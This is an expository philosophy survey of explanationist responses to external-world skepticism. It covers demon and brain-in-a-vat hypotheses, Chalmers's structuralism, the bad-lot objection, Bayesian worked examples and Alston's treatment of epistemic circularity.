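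Hasan thinks a demon can avoid this problem. Suppose the demon imagines a complete world of objects in space, and his ideas cause the woman's experiences. No side of a triangle can be longer than the other two put together, so he can't coherently conceive of a triangle with such a side. Every necessary truth about space then has a counterpart among his thoughts. People make mistakes about geometry and draw staircases that couldn't exist, so Hasan stipulates that the demon has infallible knowledge of such truths. This assumes a lot about the demon's mind, but it doesn't add an extra law about distances.

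McCain defended Vogel against a similar objection in a 2014 book. He argues that the demon has to choose a plan that includes an imaginary space and then stick to it. The demon might have done neither, so McCain counts this as an extra regularity. Hasan replies that the ordinary world could also have had a different spatial arrangement and might not have stayed stable, which matches the demon's choice of what to imagine and his constancy in sticking to it.

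A computer can do nearly as well as the demon. Suppose it stores three coordinates for each object and calculates distances with Pythagoras's theorem, instead of storing a separate number for every pair of objects. No set of coordinates will give distances of 3, 4 and 20 between three objects. The skeptic still has to assume that the machine uses this formula, which is contingent, but it is also contingent that ordinary space is roughly Euclidean. Given either assumption, the triangle inequality follows mathematically. Vogel's argument is therefore effective against a computer that stores an unsystematic list of distances, but much less so against one that calculates them from coordinates, as a competent programmer would design it to do.

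### Analog and digital explanations

A tree's shadow gets its outline from the shape of the tree. A program could draw the same outline from a stored description of a tree and a calculation of where the shadow would fall. BonJour similarly distinguishes two ways of explaining experience. In an *analog* explanation, the features of experience come more or less directly from the basic features of the objects behind it. A *digital* explanation combines a representation of an ordinary world with an agent or mechanism that produces the experiences a person would have if that world were real. The ordinary-world hypothesis is analog, while the hypotheses of a demon who imagines a world and a computer that calculates experiences from a model are both digital.

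BonJour thinks digital explanations are arbitrary. A demon, a god or a computer could produce the same experience, and there seems to be no basis for preferring one to another. Hasan is unconvinced, because a skeptic can agree that there are countless digital hypotheses and no way to choose among them, then reply that this gives the ordinary-world explanation more rivals.

BonJour also objects that digital explanations are parasitic on analog ones. The demon's method works only if an ordinary world would produce experiences like the woman's, since otherwise he would be copying the wrong thing, and if he succeeds in copying that world's effects. The ordinary-world hypothesis needs only the first condition. BonJour tentatively concludes that it is exposed to fewer problems and so more likely to be true.

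He saw a difficulty himself. Two claims together are usually less probable than either one alone, but not if one is certain to be true. If an all-powerful God is doing the copying, it may be a necessary truth that he succeeds, in which case the second condition doesn't make the skeptic's explanation any less probable.

Another problem would remain even if God could fail. BonJour's two conditions concern whether a hypothesis would explain experience if it were true, not how probable it is. A flight simulator gives a pilot the right views only if its designers have worked out how a real plane would move. A pilot who woke up at the controls with no memory of how she got there couldn't conclude from this that she was probably in a plane. She would need to know something about how common planes and simulators are and how people come to be in them.

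Vogel, too, has argued that BonJour's use of inference to the best explanation against the skeptic fails, though he thinks we can learn a good deal from it. A central question for him is whether the coherence of a person's experience makes it more likely to be accurate. As with the vat hypothesis, the answer seems to depend on whether the skeptic makes the coherence part of her hypothesis.

### One law of projection

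Hasan argues that the ordinary-world hypothesis explains many things by one kind of process, while the computer hypothesis needs many separate explanations. In the ordinary world, the same geometry explains the changing images of the coin, the matchbox and the trees beside the train.

In the computer, the coin's file has to produce an image file for each position of the viewer. Hasan asks what law connects the coin's file to these images. Each position might have its own separate connection to an image, so that the input for a view from 30° above the table activates one file and the input for 60° activates another. The computer would then have a counterpart for each object, position and image in the ordinary world, which would make it isomorphic in Vogel's sense. But the connections between positions and images in the ordinary world are all cases of projection, whereas those in the computer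 need not have anything in common. Hasan concludes that a skeptic can copy the causal structure without copying the unity of the explanation.

This is a good objection to a computer that works from a lookup table, but graphics programs don't have to work that way. A program can treat the viewer's eye as the origin and describe each point by its distance *x* to her right, *y* above her and *z* in front of her. On a window at distance *f* from the eye, the point's image is then at

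$$(x',y')=\left(\frac{fx}{z},\frac{fy}{z}\right)$$

Suppose the window is 1 meter away and a leaf is 2 meters to the right, 1 meter up and 4 meters ahead. Its image is 0.5 meters to the right and 0.25 meters up. If the leaf is 8 meters ahead, both numbers are half as large. The program applies this rule to every visible point of every object, and the coin, the matchbox and the trees are all drawn correctly.

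A defender could object that the program might have used a different rule, such as dividing by *z*², whereas geometry fixes what a projection looks like. But geometry fixes what reaches the eye only if light travels in straight lines, which is a contingent law. So each hypothesis has one contingent rule that covers all the images. The computer may need thousands of electrical steps to do the division, but many physical steps also lie between a coin and an experience of it.

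Hasan's next argument is directed at digital hypotheses but also applies to the graphics program. He points out that a deceiver must intend to deceive, and nothing in the ordinary world corresponds to this intention. McCain likewise observes that a demon "bent on deception" raises questions nobody can answer, such as why he picked this victim and what he hopes to achieve.

The skeptic could instead suppose that the demon's ideas cause experiences without his intending them to. Hasan replies that the hypothesis then explains less. The demon has ideas of the far side of the Moon, the back of the wardrobe and every microbe on the desk. The woman experiences none of these, only things near her that are big enough to see. In the ordinary world, this is because only some things affect her eyes. If all the demon's ideas are equally able to cause experiences, the hypothesis doesn't explain why so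 few of them do.

This works against the daydreaming demon, but a graphics program can include a simulated body with simulated eyes. Their position sets the point of view, and an object produces an experience only if simulated light from it reaches them. The wardrobe's back stays hidden for the same reason as in a real bedroom. The last step, from simulated nerves to the woman's experience, corresponds to the step from real nerves to experience.

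The skeptic's hypothesis still has parts that the ordinary world lacks. It needs a processor to run the program, memory to hold it, and some reason why the machine simulates a world of objects in space instead of running some other program or none. If the computer is a physical machine in a room, as in the usual story about the brain in a vat, the hypothesis already includes a real space with real objects in it, and adds a simulated one. The ordinary world has an unexplained history too, but so does a world in which somebody built such a computer.

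So Hasan is right that the ordinary world explains experience with fewer parts, but his argument doesn't show that the skeptic must explain the images one by one. The extra machinery makes her hypothesis less probable, but how much less depends on the prior probability of that machinery.

### Would a simulated life be full of false beliefs?

David Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* (2018), denies what most of this debate assumes, that a person in the simulation would be wrong about nearly everything. He argues that if we have spent our whole lives in a simulation, there are still tables, trees and hands, but they consist of computation. A woman could then reasonably believe that there is a cat on the rug without first rejecting the simulation hypothesis. Chalmers therefore rejects step 1 of the skeptic's argument as Huemer sets it out, though for a quite different reason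 from the one Dretske gives in his zebra example.

Chalmers's argument has two premises. The first is that claims about the physical world are equivalent to claims about structure, meaning which properties stand in which causal relations to one another and to experience. The second is that a complete simulation of a world has the same structure as that world. So if "There is a table in the kitchen" would be true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world. Chalmers limits the conclusion to positive claims, because a simulation also contains things that the ordinary world doesn't, such as the processor.

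Mass illustrates the first premise. Chalmers thinks that when people talk about mass, they mean whatever makes things hard to accelerate, is subject to gravity and normally causes experiences of heaviness. Philosophers have a method for spelling this out, which they owe largely to Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis. Start with a theory that uses the word "mass," and write it as *T*(mass). Then replace the word with a variable:

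$$\exists\varphi\;T(\varphi)$$

This formula means that some property *φ* does everything the theory attributes to mass, but it doesn't specify what *φ* is like in itself. In a simulation, *φ* could be a number in a data array that determines how simulated objects respond to simulated forces.

Structure can't be purely mathematical, though. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that if a theory claims only that some relations have a certain mathematical pattern, it is true of any world with the right number of things, since one can always define relations that fit. Chalmers therefore requires the properties to be reasonably natural and the relations between them to be causal, so a random heap of sand doesn't simulate Paris just because someone could pair its grains with the city's buildings.

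One objection is that the Empire State Building has a mass of 331 million kilograms, while a perfect simulation of it might run on circuits that weigh a few grams. Chalmers agrees that the simulated building doesn't have that mass if we are in an ordinary world and built the simulation ourselves, because we use "mass" for the property that plays the role of mass in *our* surroundings. But if we have always been in a simulation, a computational property plays that role for us, and the building we call the Empire State Building has 331 million kilograms of it.

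Another objection to the second premise is that simulations differ from ordinary worlds in structure. In a simulation, a processor mediates every cause, the laws of nature have exceptions, and the operator could switch everything off. Chalmers replies that we could discover similar things about an ordinary universe. If physicists found a deeper level beneath mass, or if a god turned out to be sustaining the laws of nature, nobody would conclude that bricks have no mass.

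### Is simulated space a kind of space?

Chalmers considers space the hardest case. One tempting view is that people know what it is for something to be square or a meter away, and that this is more than knowing what causes certain experiences. A file has no shape of the relevant kind, so on this view beliefs about the shapes of things would be false in a simulation.

Chalmers compares space with color. An apple seems to have a simple red quality spread over its surface. There is no scientific reason to believe in such a quality, but people still correctly call apples red. Similarly, some physical theories suggest that space depends on something more basic. If one of them is true, some people are still six feet tall. Chalmers concludes that a property counts as spatial if it plays the right role: things tend to move through it continuously, they tend to interact more strongly when they are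 close, and it normally causes spatial experiences.

Vogel replies to Chalmers in *Space, Structuralism, and Skepticism* (2019) that distance obeys necessary truths, such as the triangle inequality, which other relations with the same causal profile need not obey. He had already used the triangle inequality against the skeptic, to argue that a simulated world is a worse explanation of experience. Here he uses it to argue that the relations in a simulated world aren't distances.

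The computer that calculates distances from coordinates makes this reply less convincing, since its pseudo-distances always obey the inequality. Vogel can still insist that real distances must obey it, whereas someone could have programmed the computer differently. But if physicists found that distance depends on something more basic, which could have been arranged so that nothing like distance resulted, it would be odd to conclude that London isn't really north of Paris. Chalmers seems to have the better case about ordinary beliefs like this. But if someone uses "distance" to mean a basic feature of reality, their belief would be false in a simulation, and perhaps in an ordinary world too.

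### What structuralism leaves unanswered

Chalmers still needs inference to the best explanation for one kind of case. If random stimulation happened to give a brain a lifetime of orderly experiences, nothing around it would have the structure of a table, and its beliefs about tables would be false. Chalmers rules this out because it leaves the order in experience unexplained. This comparison is much easier than the one Vogel and Hasan attempt, in which the rival explains everything.

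Beliefs about ordinary objects also remain true in simulations that need less computation. If the computer simulates only the solar system in detail, or only things large enough to see, beliefs about distant galaxies or about electrons may be false, but the belief that there is a table in the kitchen is still true.

Beliefs about other people are harder to defend against skepticism. A simulation could reproduce how a woman's friends behave without giving them any experiences. Chalmers treats this as a separate problem, since a table would exist even if her friends had no minds. But many things people care most about, such as whether anyone loves them, depend on other minds. Helton, in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, suggests that skepticism about the external world may be two problems with different solutions, one about knowledge that depends on other minds and one about knowledge that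 doesn't.

Structuralism also doesn't protect a person's current perceptual beliefs if scientists put her brain in a vat last night. She learned the word "cat" from real cats, so her belief that there is now a cat on the rug is false. Chalmers points out that she would still be right about where she was born and about Paris being in France, so her mistake isn't global.

Explanatory considerations are more useful here than against a lifelong simulation. The story about last night includes an ordinary world up to yesterday and adds an operation, a computer and a motive. It also implies that the woman's older memories are mostly accurate. If she remembers that nobody knew how to keep a brain alive in a vat and feed it a convincing world, that memory is evidence against the story, and the skeptic can't dismiss it without changing the story. The skeptic could add that the scientists kept their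 work secret or altered the woman's memories, but would then have even more to explain.

Local deceptions are more ordinary. The cat on the rug might be a stuffed toy, the zebra might be a painted mule, and the thermometer might have jammed at 20 °C. Each of these can happen in a world that is otherwise as common sense supposes, so neither the geometry of projection nor the structure of the universe rules it out. Chalmers sets such cases aside, though he allows that a skeptic may be able to use them to cast doubt on every belief, one at a time. But people can often test for them, for example by picking up the cat or putting the thermometer in the fridge.

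## Whether the best explanation is probably true

Someone can agree that the ordinary-world hypothesis explains her experiences better than any rival she has heard of and still doubt that it is true. The rivals together may be more probable than it is, as in the earlier case of seven rivals with a probability of 10% each.

Prasetya's *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* discusses Nevin Climenhaga's 2017 example with four urns. A first coin flip selects a pair of urns, 1 and 4 for heads or 2 and 3 for tails. A second flip selects one urn from the pair, and someone draws a black ball from it.

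| Urn | Contents | Chance of drawing black | Probability of the urn, given black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 white | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 black, 2 white | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3 black, 1 white | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4 black | 1 | 0.44 |

Suppose one explanation is better than another if it makes the evidence more probable. Then urn 4 is the best explanation among the urns, but tails on the first flip is a better explanation than heads, because the chance of drawing black is 0.625 after tails and 0.5 after heads. Someone who infers the best explanation both times will believe that the ball came from urn 4 and that the first flip landed tails, which can't both be true. Urn 4 is the most probable urn, but there is a 56% chance that the ball came from urn 2 or 3.

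McCain and Poston conclude in *Dispelling the Disjunction Objection to Explanatory Inference* (2019) that this problem doesn't discredit inference to the best explanation. Like Lipton, they limit the inference to explanations that are good enough. Schupbach points out in *On the logical structure of best explanations* (2023) that explanations don't always compete. If exposure to pesticides and a genetic variant together best explain a patient's illness, a doctor should infer both. So before adding up the probabilities of rival explanations, one should check that they actually compete. For example, "her senses are accurate about shape" and "her senses mislead her about color" could both be true.

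### The best of a bad lot

The urns are an easy case because the list of explanations is complete. Real lists seldom are, so van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the best explanation on the list may be only the best of a bad lot. To conclude that it is probably true, we need a reason to think that the list includes the true explanation. He found it implausible that people are naturally good at thinking of the true one. There are probably many theories nobody has formulated that would explain the evidence just as well, and most of them must be false because they contradict one another. He thought we should treat our own theory as a random member of this group unless we know something that sets it apart.

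The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the problem to a mismatch between a comparative premise ("this is the best of these explanations") and an absolute conclusion ("this is true"). Theo Kuipers removes the mismatch by inferring only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the others considered. That doesn't much help someone decide whether to trust her eyes, because even the best explanation considered could be far from the truth.

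One of Peter Lipton's two replies was to complete the list by adding "none of the above." If the list contains Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, the new entry is that both are false. One of the three must then be true. But the new entry predicts almost nothing, so it will rank near the bottom even if an unlisted theory would have been an excellent explanation.

Lipton also replied that van Fraassen can't consistently grant that scientists rank theories well while doubting that the theories they rank include the true one. To rank theories well, scientists need background theories that are mostly true. They chose those background theories by ranking too, so the theories they ranked earlier must often have included the true one. Even if this argument works for science, a person who doubts her senses has no record of earlier successes to appeal to.

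Jonah Schupbach replied that the objection finds a fault in what people apply the rule of inference to, not in the rule itself. Similarly, someone who reasons validly from false premises can reach a false conclusion without any fault in the logic. This seems right about the rule, but to know whether to believe a particular conclusion, we also need a good list of candidate explanations. Dellsén argues in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (2017) that Schupbach's reply and both of Lipton's fail.

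Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, adds the missing condition to the rule. A person may infer the best explanation only if she already has certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, so she can use the rule only fairly late in an inquiry. The inquiry about the external world has gone on for centuries, but most of the alternatives philosophers have proposed are variations on one idea, a deceiver who produces our experiences. An argument that applied to all these variations at once would therefore help.

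### What a vat theory predicts

When two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, their prior probabilities determine which is more probable. So for a skeptical hypothesis to be about as probable as the ordinary-world hypothesis, it must predict orderly experience about as well and have a comparable prior. Huemer argues that no brain-in-a-vat theory meets both conditions.

Huemer distinguishes a broad brain-in-a-vat theory, which mentions only the scientists, their computer and the brain, from a narrow one, which adds that the scientists give the brain the experiences of a normal person. He argues that the broad theory should lead us to expect static. To illustrate why, he had a program fill a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points with colors chosen at random from 16.7 million. He produced 200 images this way, and they all looked alike to the human eye.

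The skeptic can answer that the scientists wouldn't choose at random, so Huemer also considers what purposes they might have. They might want to give the brain pleasure or a sensation of purple, to make a funny or artistic simulation, or to preview their own future. Few possible purposes call for an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century. The equipment would also have to run without noticeable failures or delays, and the programmers would have to write an enormous program without noticeable bugs.

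Another reply is that the ordinary-world hypothesis doesn't predict a person's experiences either. It is compatible with her being an octopus or living on Mars. Huemer agrees that neither theory predicts the details, and he compares them only on broad features, such as whether experience seems to be of lasting objects. The ordinary-world hypothesis has to assume that there are lasting objects that obey laws, but so does the vat theory, since a vat and a computer are lasting objects. If perception is accurate, though, the order in the world also appears in experience. On the vat theory, the brain's experiences don't correspond to the objects around it, so the order in the laboratory is no reason to expect order in them.

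Huemer compares the vat theory with an imagined reply to Isaac Newton. Newton showed that gravity explains why the planets move in ellipses, and a philosopher might have replied that God simply pushes them along those ellipses. But God could have pushed them along any other paths, or changed the paths on January 1, 1787, so the observed motions would be very improbable if this theory were true.

These arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. The principle can give inconsistent answers. Suppose a 100-mile drive took between one and two hours. If every duration is equally likely, the probability that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If every speed from 50 to 100 miles per hour is equally likely, the probability is 2/3. Huemer prefers 2/3, because the speed explains the duration.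 He likewise thinks we should apply the principle to the scientists and their equipment, since they explain the brain's experiences. His argument therefore depends more on the scientists' likely purposes than on the random images.

### A worked example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the ordinary-world hypothesis and the generic vat theory start with equal priors. Orderly experience has a probability of 0.5 if the first is true and 0.001 if the second is. If a woman finds that her experience is orderly, the odds become 500 to 1 in favor of the ordinary world.

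The skeptic tailors her theory by adding that the scientists want to produce orderly experience. This version also gives order a probability of 0.5. But it is one version of the generic theory, so it gets only a share of that theory's prior probability. If its share is *s*, it contributes 0.5 × *s* to the probability of order on the generic theory. That probability is 0.001 in total, so *s* can't be more than 0.002.

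| Hypothesis | Relative prior | Probability of order | Prior × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generic vat theory | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Tailored vat theory | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The odds against the tailored theory are still 500 to 1. A version that made order certain would do no better, because its share of the prior couldn't be more than 0.001. Huemer compares this to pushing down a bump in a rug, only to have the bump come up somewhere else. The same limit applies to isomorphic hypotheses, such as Vogel's computer with a file for every object, if they are versions of the generic theory.

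The equal priors are an assumption. Huemer admits he has very little idea what the prior of the ordinary-world hypothesis is. He claims only that the two broad theories are about equally simple and general, so the vat theory shouldn't start with a vastly higher prior. If it started with ten times the prior, the odds would still be 50 to 1 in favor of the ordinary world. A skeptic might deny that there are any such priors. Huemer replies that the skeptic then can't claim the ordinary world is improbable, because not knowing a probability is different from knowing it is low.

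### A simulator with a motive

The figure of 0.001 is a bigger assumption. It amounts to supposing that hardly anyone who could feed experiences to a brain would want to copy an ordinary world. If instead one in ten would, and each of them would produce order with a probability of 0.5 while the others never would, the probability of order on the generic theory is 0.05 and the odds fall to 10 to 1. If half would, the odds are only 2 to 1. If all would, orderly experience doesn't favor either theory, and the woman is left with her priors.

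Huemer's list of purposes doesn't rule out such figures. A funny or artistic simulation would probably contain people and objects, so it would be orderly too. These purposes count against the vat theory only if the evidence includes the fact that most of life isn't especially funny or artistic. The purposes also needn't be equally likely. People make flight simulators and climate models resemble the real world because that makes them useful, but few people would build a machine just to produce a sensation of purple. If the brain is part of the simulation, the computer can pause the brain along with everything else, so the subject won't notice any delays.

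However, the skeptic can't just assume high figures. What people know about simulators comes from the world they experience, and if that world is a simulation, the people who run it may have quite different interests from the simulators found within it. Huemer's low estimate also relies on imagining what such people would want. Orderly experience heavily favors the ordinary world only if simulators rarely copy ordinary worlds, and experience can't establish that without assuming that the world isn't a simulation.

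If someone proposed a mechanism that could produce only experiences more or less like ours, the theory would avoid the vat theory's weakness, and Huemer would count it as serious instead of skeptical. His example is Copernicus's theory, which contradicted the appearance that the Sun goes around the Earth but explained why planets sometimes seem to move backward. If they hadn't seemed to, that would have counted against the theory.

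This makes the bad lot objection less threatening to perception. The true theory of the world may well be one nobody has thought of, but it could be true without making most perceptual beliefs false. Copernicus changed what people believed about the Sun without giving them any reason to doubt that there was a cat on the rug. The objection threatens perception only if the missing theory implies that most perceptual beliefs are false.

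### Does being explanatory count as evidence?

The worked example uses only priors and likelihoods, which leaves open whether a hypothesis gains further support because it would explain the evidence.

Van Fraassen argued that it had better not. Suppose a woman expects that Bayes's rule will put a hypothesis at 60% if a certain piece of evidence arrives, but that she will then add 10 points because the hypothesis explains the evidence so well. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the evidence will arrive. A bookmaker who knows all this can arrange three deals that she considers fair:

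- She sells him, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the hypothesis is true. They cancel the sale if the evidence doesn't arrive.
- If the evidence does arrive, she buys the ticket back for 70 cents.
- On the side, she wins 5 cents if the evidence arrives and loses 5 cents if it doesn't.

If the evidence arrives, she loses 10 cents on the ticket and wins 5 on the side bet. If it doesn't, she loses 5 cents on the side bet. Either way, she loses 5 cents. Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that it may be worth accepting one kind of loss to gain a different kind of benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some work by Igor Douven and others suggests that a rule with an explanatory bonus can, on average, give the true hypothesis a high probability sooner.

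William Roche and Elliott Sober gave a different argument in 2013. Roche and Sober (2014), in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, state its main claim as

$$\Pr(H\mid O\;\&\;E)=\Pr(H\mid O)$$

where *H* is a hypothesis, *O* is an observation, and *E* is the proposition that *H* would explain *O* if both were true. In other words, once we have taken the observation into account, learning that the hypothesis would explain it makes no difference.

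In Prasetya's version of their main example, Smith is a heavy smoker who has a 60% probability of having lung cancer, given how often smokers get cancer in the data. Learning that smoking causes cancer doesn't change this probability, because the data already reflect any effect smoking has on cancer rates.

McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, reply that an explanation can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change when new evidence comes in. Suppose the 60% came from 1,000 heavy smokers, 600 of whom had cancer, and we then meet 100 more who don't. Someone who knows only the frequencies should lower her estimate to 600/1,100, or about 55%. McCain and Poston think that someone who also knows that smoking causes cancer should lower it less. As Prasetya points out, this would make the prediction about Smith more resilient, but a defender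 of inference to the best explanation needs support for the explanatory hypothesis, which here is that smoking causes cancer.

The smoking example is also unusual because the data fix the probability so precisely. Nobody has data on how often worlds are simulations. Lipton and others suggested that when people would otherwise be guessing, they can use the quality of an explanation to estimate its prior and likelihood. On this view, explanation helps someone comparing the ordinary world with the vat, even if it would add nothing for someone who already knew all the probabilities.

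Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, objects that this approach puts the same explanatory defect sometimes in the prior and sometimes in the likelihood, so explanation itself no longer counts. He proposes instead that a hypothesis gains credibility if it offers the kind of explanation we have found for similar facts. This requires no fixed list of virtues, and other evidence can outweigh explanatory quality. For example, the Sun and Moon look almost the same size from Earth because the Sun is about 400 times as wide and about 400 times as far away. A common cause would explain this match better than coincidence does, but coincidence is better supported overall.

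Lange also replied directly to Roche and Sober, arguing that it is unfair to describe inference to the best explanation as positing a "magical connection" between explanation and confirmation. His own account seems to work better for instruments than for perception as a whole. Someone who knows why other thermometers have stuck at one reading has some idea of what kind of explanation to expect when hers sticks. But a skeptic about the external world won't grant that we know what explained any similar facts.

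### Belief and degrees of belief

Odds of 500 to 1 that the world is ordinary correspond to a probability of about 99.8%, but that may not be enough to justify a woman with those odds in simply believing it. If she holds one ticket in a fair lottery with 501 tickets, the probability that her ticket will lose is exactly the same, and some philosophers deny that she is justified in believing that it will. If she were, she could justifiably believe the same of every ticket, although she knows that one of them will win.

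Huemer thinks the cases differ because a ticket holder knows that her reason for expecting her ticket to lose applies equally to the winning ticket, while the woman has no such knowledge about her reason for rejecting the vat theory. She would be in the ticket holder's position only if she knew that some skeptical hypothesis was true and rejected each one because there were so many others.

Prasetya uses an example from Lara Buchak to argue that explanations matter for belief. Your phone is missing, and either Jake or Barbara stole it. You know nothing about them except that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, so the probability that Jake took it is 10/11, or about 91%. Buchak thinks you shouldn't believe he did. In Prasetya's variation, men and women are equally likely to steal phones, but yours contained pictures of Jake committing a crime, which raises the probability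 that he took it to 91%. Now it seems reasonable to believe he did. Prasetya argues that in the second case you understand why Jake would have taken the phone, and that such understanding can help justify a belief without making it more probable.

To develop this idea, Prasetya borrows Hannes Leitgeb's view that a belief is justified if its probability is high and would stay high given any new information one doesn't already rule out. Explanations that unify many facts tend to be stable in this way. For example, when nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was off course, they kept Newton's theory, looked for another planet, and found Neptune.

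The ordinary-world hypothesis is extremely stable, since giving it up would mean revising nearly everything else we believe. Stability can't be enough by itself, because conspiracy theories also tie many facts together and their believers are reluctant to revise them. Prasetya's view also requires a high probability, so the ordinary-world hypothesis must still be more probable than the vat theory.

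The bad lot objection is strongest against a rule for fully believing the best explanation. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, separates such ambitious readings of inference to the best explanation from the modest claim that a hypothesis's explanatory benefits are one consideration in its favor. On the modest reading, a person can become more confident in her senses because their accuracy would explain her experiences, even if she doesn't have enough evidence to believe that they are accurate.

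### Littlejohn's doubts about the data

Littlejohn (2014), in *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism*, accepts for the sake of argument that inference to the best explanation can justify beliefs, but worries that the defender can't access the facts she wants to explain. She wants to explain why her experiences cohere within and across the senses, and why things usually appear when and how she expects. Like BonJour's sensory routes, these facts all involve past experiences that she has to remember. But scientists who can fake the experience of a beach could also have created the brain a moment ago and given it false memories of a long and orderly life.

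Littlejohn uses this to pose a dilemma for a defender of the explanatory argument, who holds that a single experience of seeing her hands can't justify her in believing that she has hands, because a brain in a vat could have the same experience. A brain in a vat could also have the same apparent memories. If that disqualifies the experience, it should disqualify each memory too, which leaves her with no data to explain. If memories can justify beliefs even though they might be fake, there seems to be no principled reason why the experience can't directly justify her belief that she has hands. James Pryor holds a view of this second kind, on which a person can see her hands, conclude that she has them, and infer that she isn't a brain in a vat, without needing the explanatory argument.

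A defender could try to rely only on present evidence. Huemer's weakest kind of order doesn't require memory, because a single view of a kitchen looks nothing like static. The woman also has many apparent memories now, and she can ask why they fit together without assuming that they are true. If the scientists had implanted them at random, they wouldn't fit. The hypothesis that the scientists made them fit on purpose does predict the fit, but it is tailored to do so and therefore has a low prior.

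This doesn't fully remove her reliance on memory, because comparing a hundred apparent memories takes time, and when she reaches the last one she has to remember what she found in the first. She could say that trusting her memory for a few minutes assumes much less than trusting her eyes about the whole external world. That seems true, but the difference is one of degree, and she still trusts at least one source before she has any explanatory argument for its reliability.

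## The charge of circularity

A woman might defend her eyesight by pointing out that she is usually right about what she sees. But she finds out that she was right mostly by looking again. If she has to rely on perception to show that perception is reliable, her argument seems circular. Critics make this charge against explanatory arguments for perception and against the rule of inference those arguments use.

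### The track-record argument

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) examines the most direct defense of perception, which is to count its successes. Suppose your friend believes she sees a goldfinch outside the window. You look yourself and find that she is right. You check many more perceptual beliefs this way, find that 97% of them are true, and conclude that perception is reliable.

You used your own eyes to check your belief about the goldfinch. You could have used a photograph, or an instrument that reads photographs, but somebody would still have had to look at something. Alston imagines a science of ecology so exact that you could calculate where the goldfinch was, as astronomers calculated where Neptune was before anyone had seen it. You would still need observations to develop the theory and more to put into the calculation.

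The track-record argument has what Alston calls epistemic circularity, because it defends a source's reliability with premises that come from that same source. This differs from *logical* circularity, in which an argument uses its conclusion as a premise and so can't support anything, as in "Perception is reliable, so perception is reliable." The premises of the track-record argument are about goldfinches and what people believed about them. The circularity appears only when someone keeps asking why you accept those premises, and you eventually have to answer that perception is reliable. It depends on the arguer's situation as well as on the argument, since a creature that could find out about goldfinches without using its senses could give the same argument without any circularity.

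Alston called a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability is epistemically circular. He found it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, but he didn't claim to have proved it. He left open the possibility that an argument with no perceptual premises could show that perception is reliable.

Surprisingly, he also held that the track-record argument can justify its conclusion. He reasoned roughly as follows:

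1. An argument can give someone justification for its conclusion if she has justification for the premises, the premises support the conclusion, and she didn't need justification for the conclusion beforehand.
2. A person has justification for a perceptual belief if she bases it on her experience in the usual way and has no overriding reason against it. She doesn't also need justification for believing that perception is reliable.
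3. So she can have justification for the premises of the track-record argument before she has any for its conclusion.
4. The premises support the conclusion by ordinary induction.
5. So the argument can give her justification for the conclusion that she didn't have before.

When she forms the beliefs she uses as premises, she acts as if perception were reliable. Alston thinks she can do that without being justified in assuming that it is.

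Step 2 is controversial. Alston defends it by supposing that experience weren't enough and that the perceiver also needed justification for believing such experiences are reliable. Someone could then ask why experience plus that belief is enough, demand a further belief about the reliability of the combination, and so on forever. If we have to stop somewhere, he asks, why not at the start? This is a good argument that something has to be enough without a further belief about its reliability. It doesn't show that experience is enough, and a skeptic would say that nothing is.

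### Crystal balls and the Matrix

By 1993 Alston thought that such an argument offers "a stone instead of bread" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*), because a crystal-ball gazer could give one too. If a gazer sees in the ball on Monday that a ship has sunk, he can check on Tuesday by looking for the wreck in the same ball. After a year of such checks he has an excellent record. If crystal balls are reliable, he has justification for his premises and therefore for his conclusion, just as a perceiver does. But people who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, and the record doesn't help if either kind could have produced it. Thomas Reid had made a similar point in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that it would be ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

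The encyclopedia entry describes it as puzzling that Alston held both views. It suggests that an argument can have justified premises that support its conclusion and still be unable to convince anyone who doubts the conclusion. In 1986, Alston thought that the track-record argument could help someone in Descartes's situation, who relies on the senses in practice while wondering whether there is good reason to. He thought it couldn't help someone who had really stopped relying on the senses, because that person wouldn't accept the premises.

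Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, argue that Alston's view has greater drawbacks than he realized. In their example, Susan forms perceptual beliefs as most people do. When Sally seems to see a lake, she concludes that there is no lake and that she is in the Matrix, a simulated world. But she always acts as if the lake were there, so she gets through life as well as Susan does.

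Sally can also compile a track record. Whenever she checks an earlier belief that there was no lake, she has the experience of a lake again, concludes again that there isn't one, and counts the earlier belief as true.

Susan, who has read Alston, gives a track-record argument for her own way of forming beliefs and concludes that she has justification for thinking it reliable. Then she realizes that Sally could do the same. This troubles her so much that she suspends judgment about whether her senses are reliable. Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame her for that. But they also think a person deserves blame for a kind of hypocrisy if she suspends judgment about a claim she believes she has justification for. If Alston is right, Susan is doing this, so she both deserves blame and doesn't. One way out is to say that circular arguments don't provide justification in disagreements of this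 sort. Lynch and Silva find no good reason to say so, which casts doubt on Alston's claim that such arguments can provide justification at all.

Alston considered someone who grows uneasy about the circularity. He thought her unease might stop her from drawing the conclusion, but that if she did draw it, she would have justification for it, however shaky she felt. This may be correct, but it gives Susan little of what she wanted. Lynch and Silva add that people who have to make practical decisions together should be able to give one another reasons they can all recognize, and a circular argument doesn't provide any.

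An explanatory argument could do better here. Susan and Sally have the same experiences, and they can discuss whether a lake or the Matrix explains those experiences better without relying on their beliefs about lakes. But they need to agree on what makes one explanation better than another.

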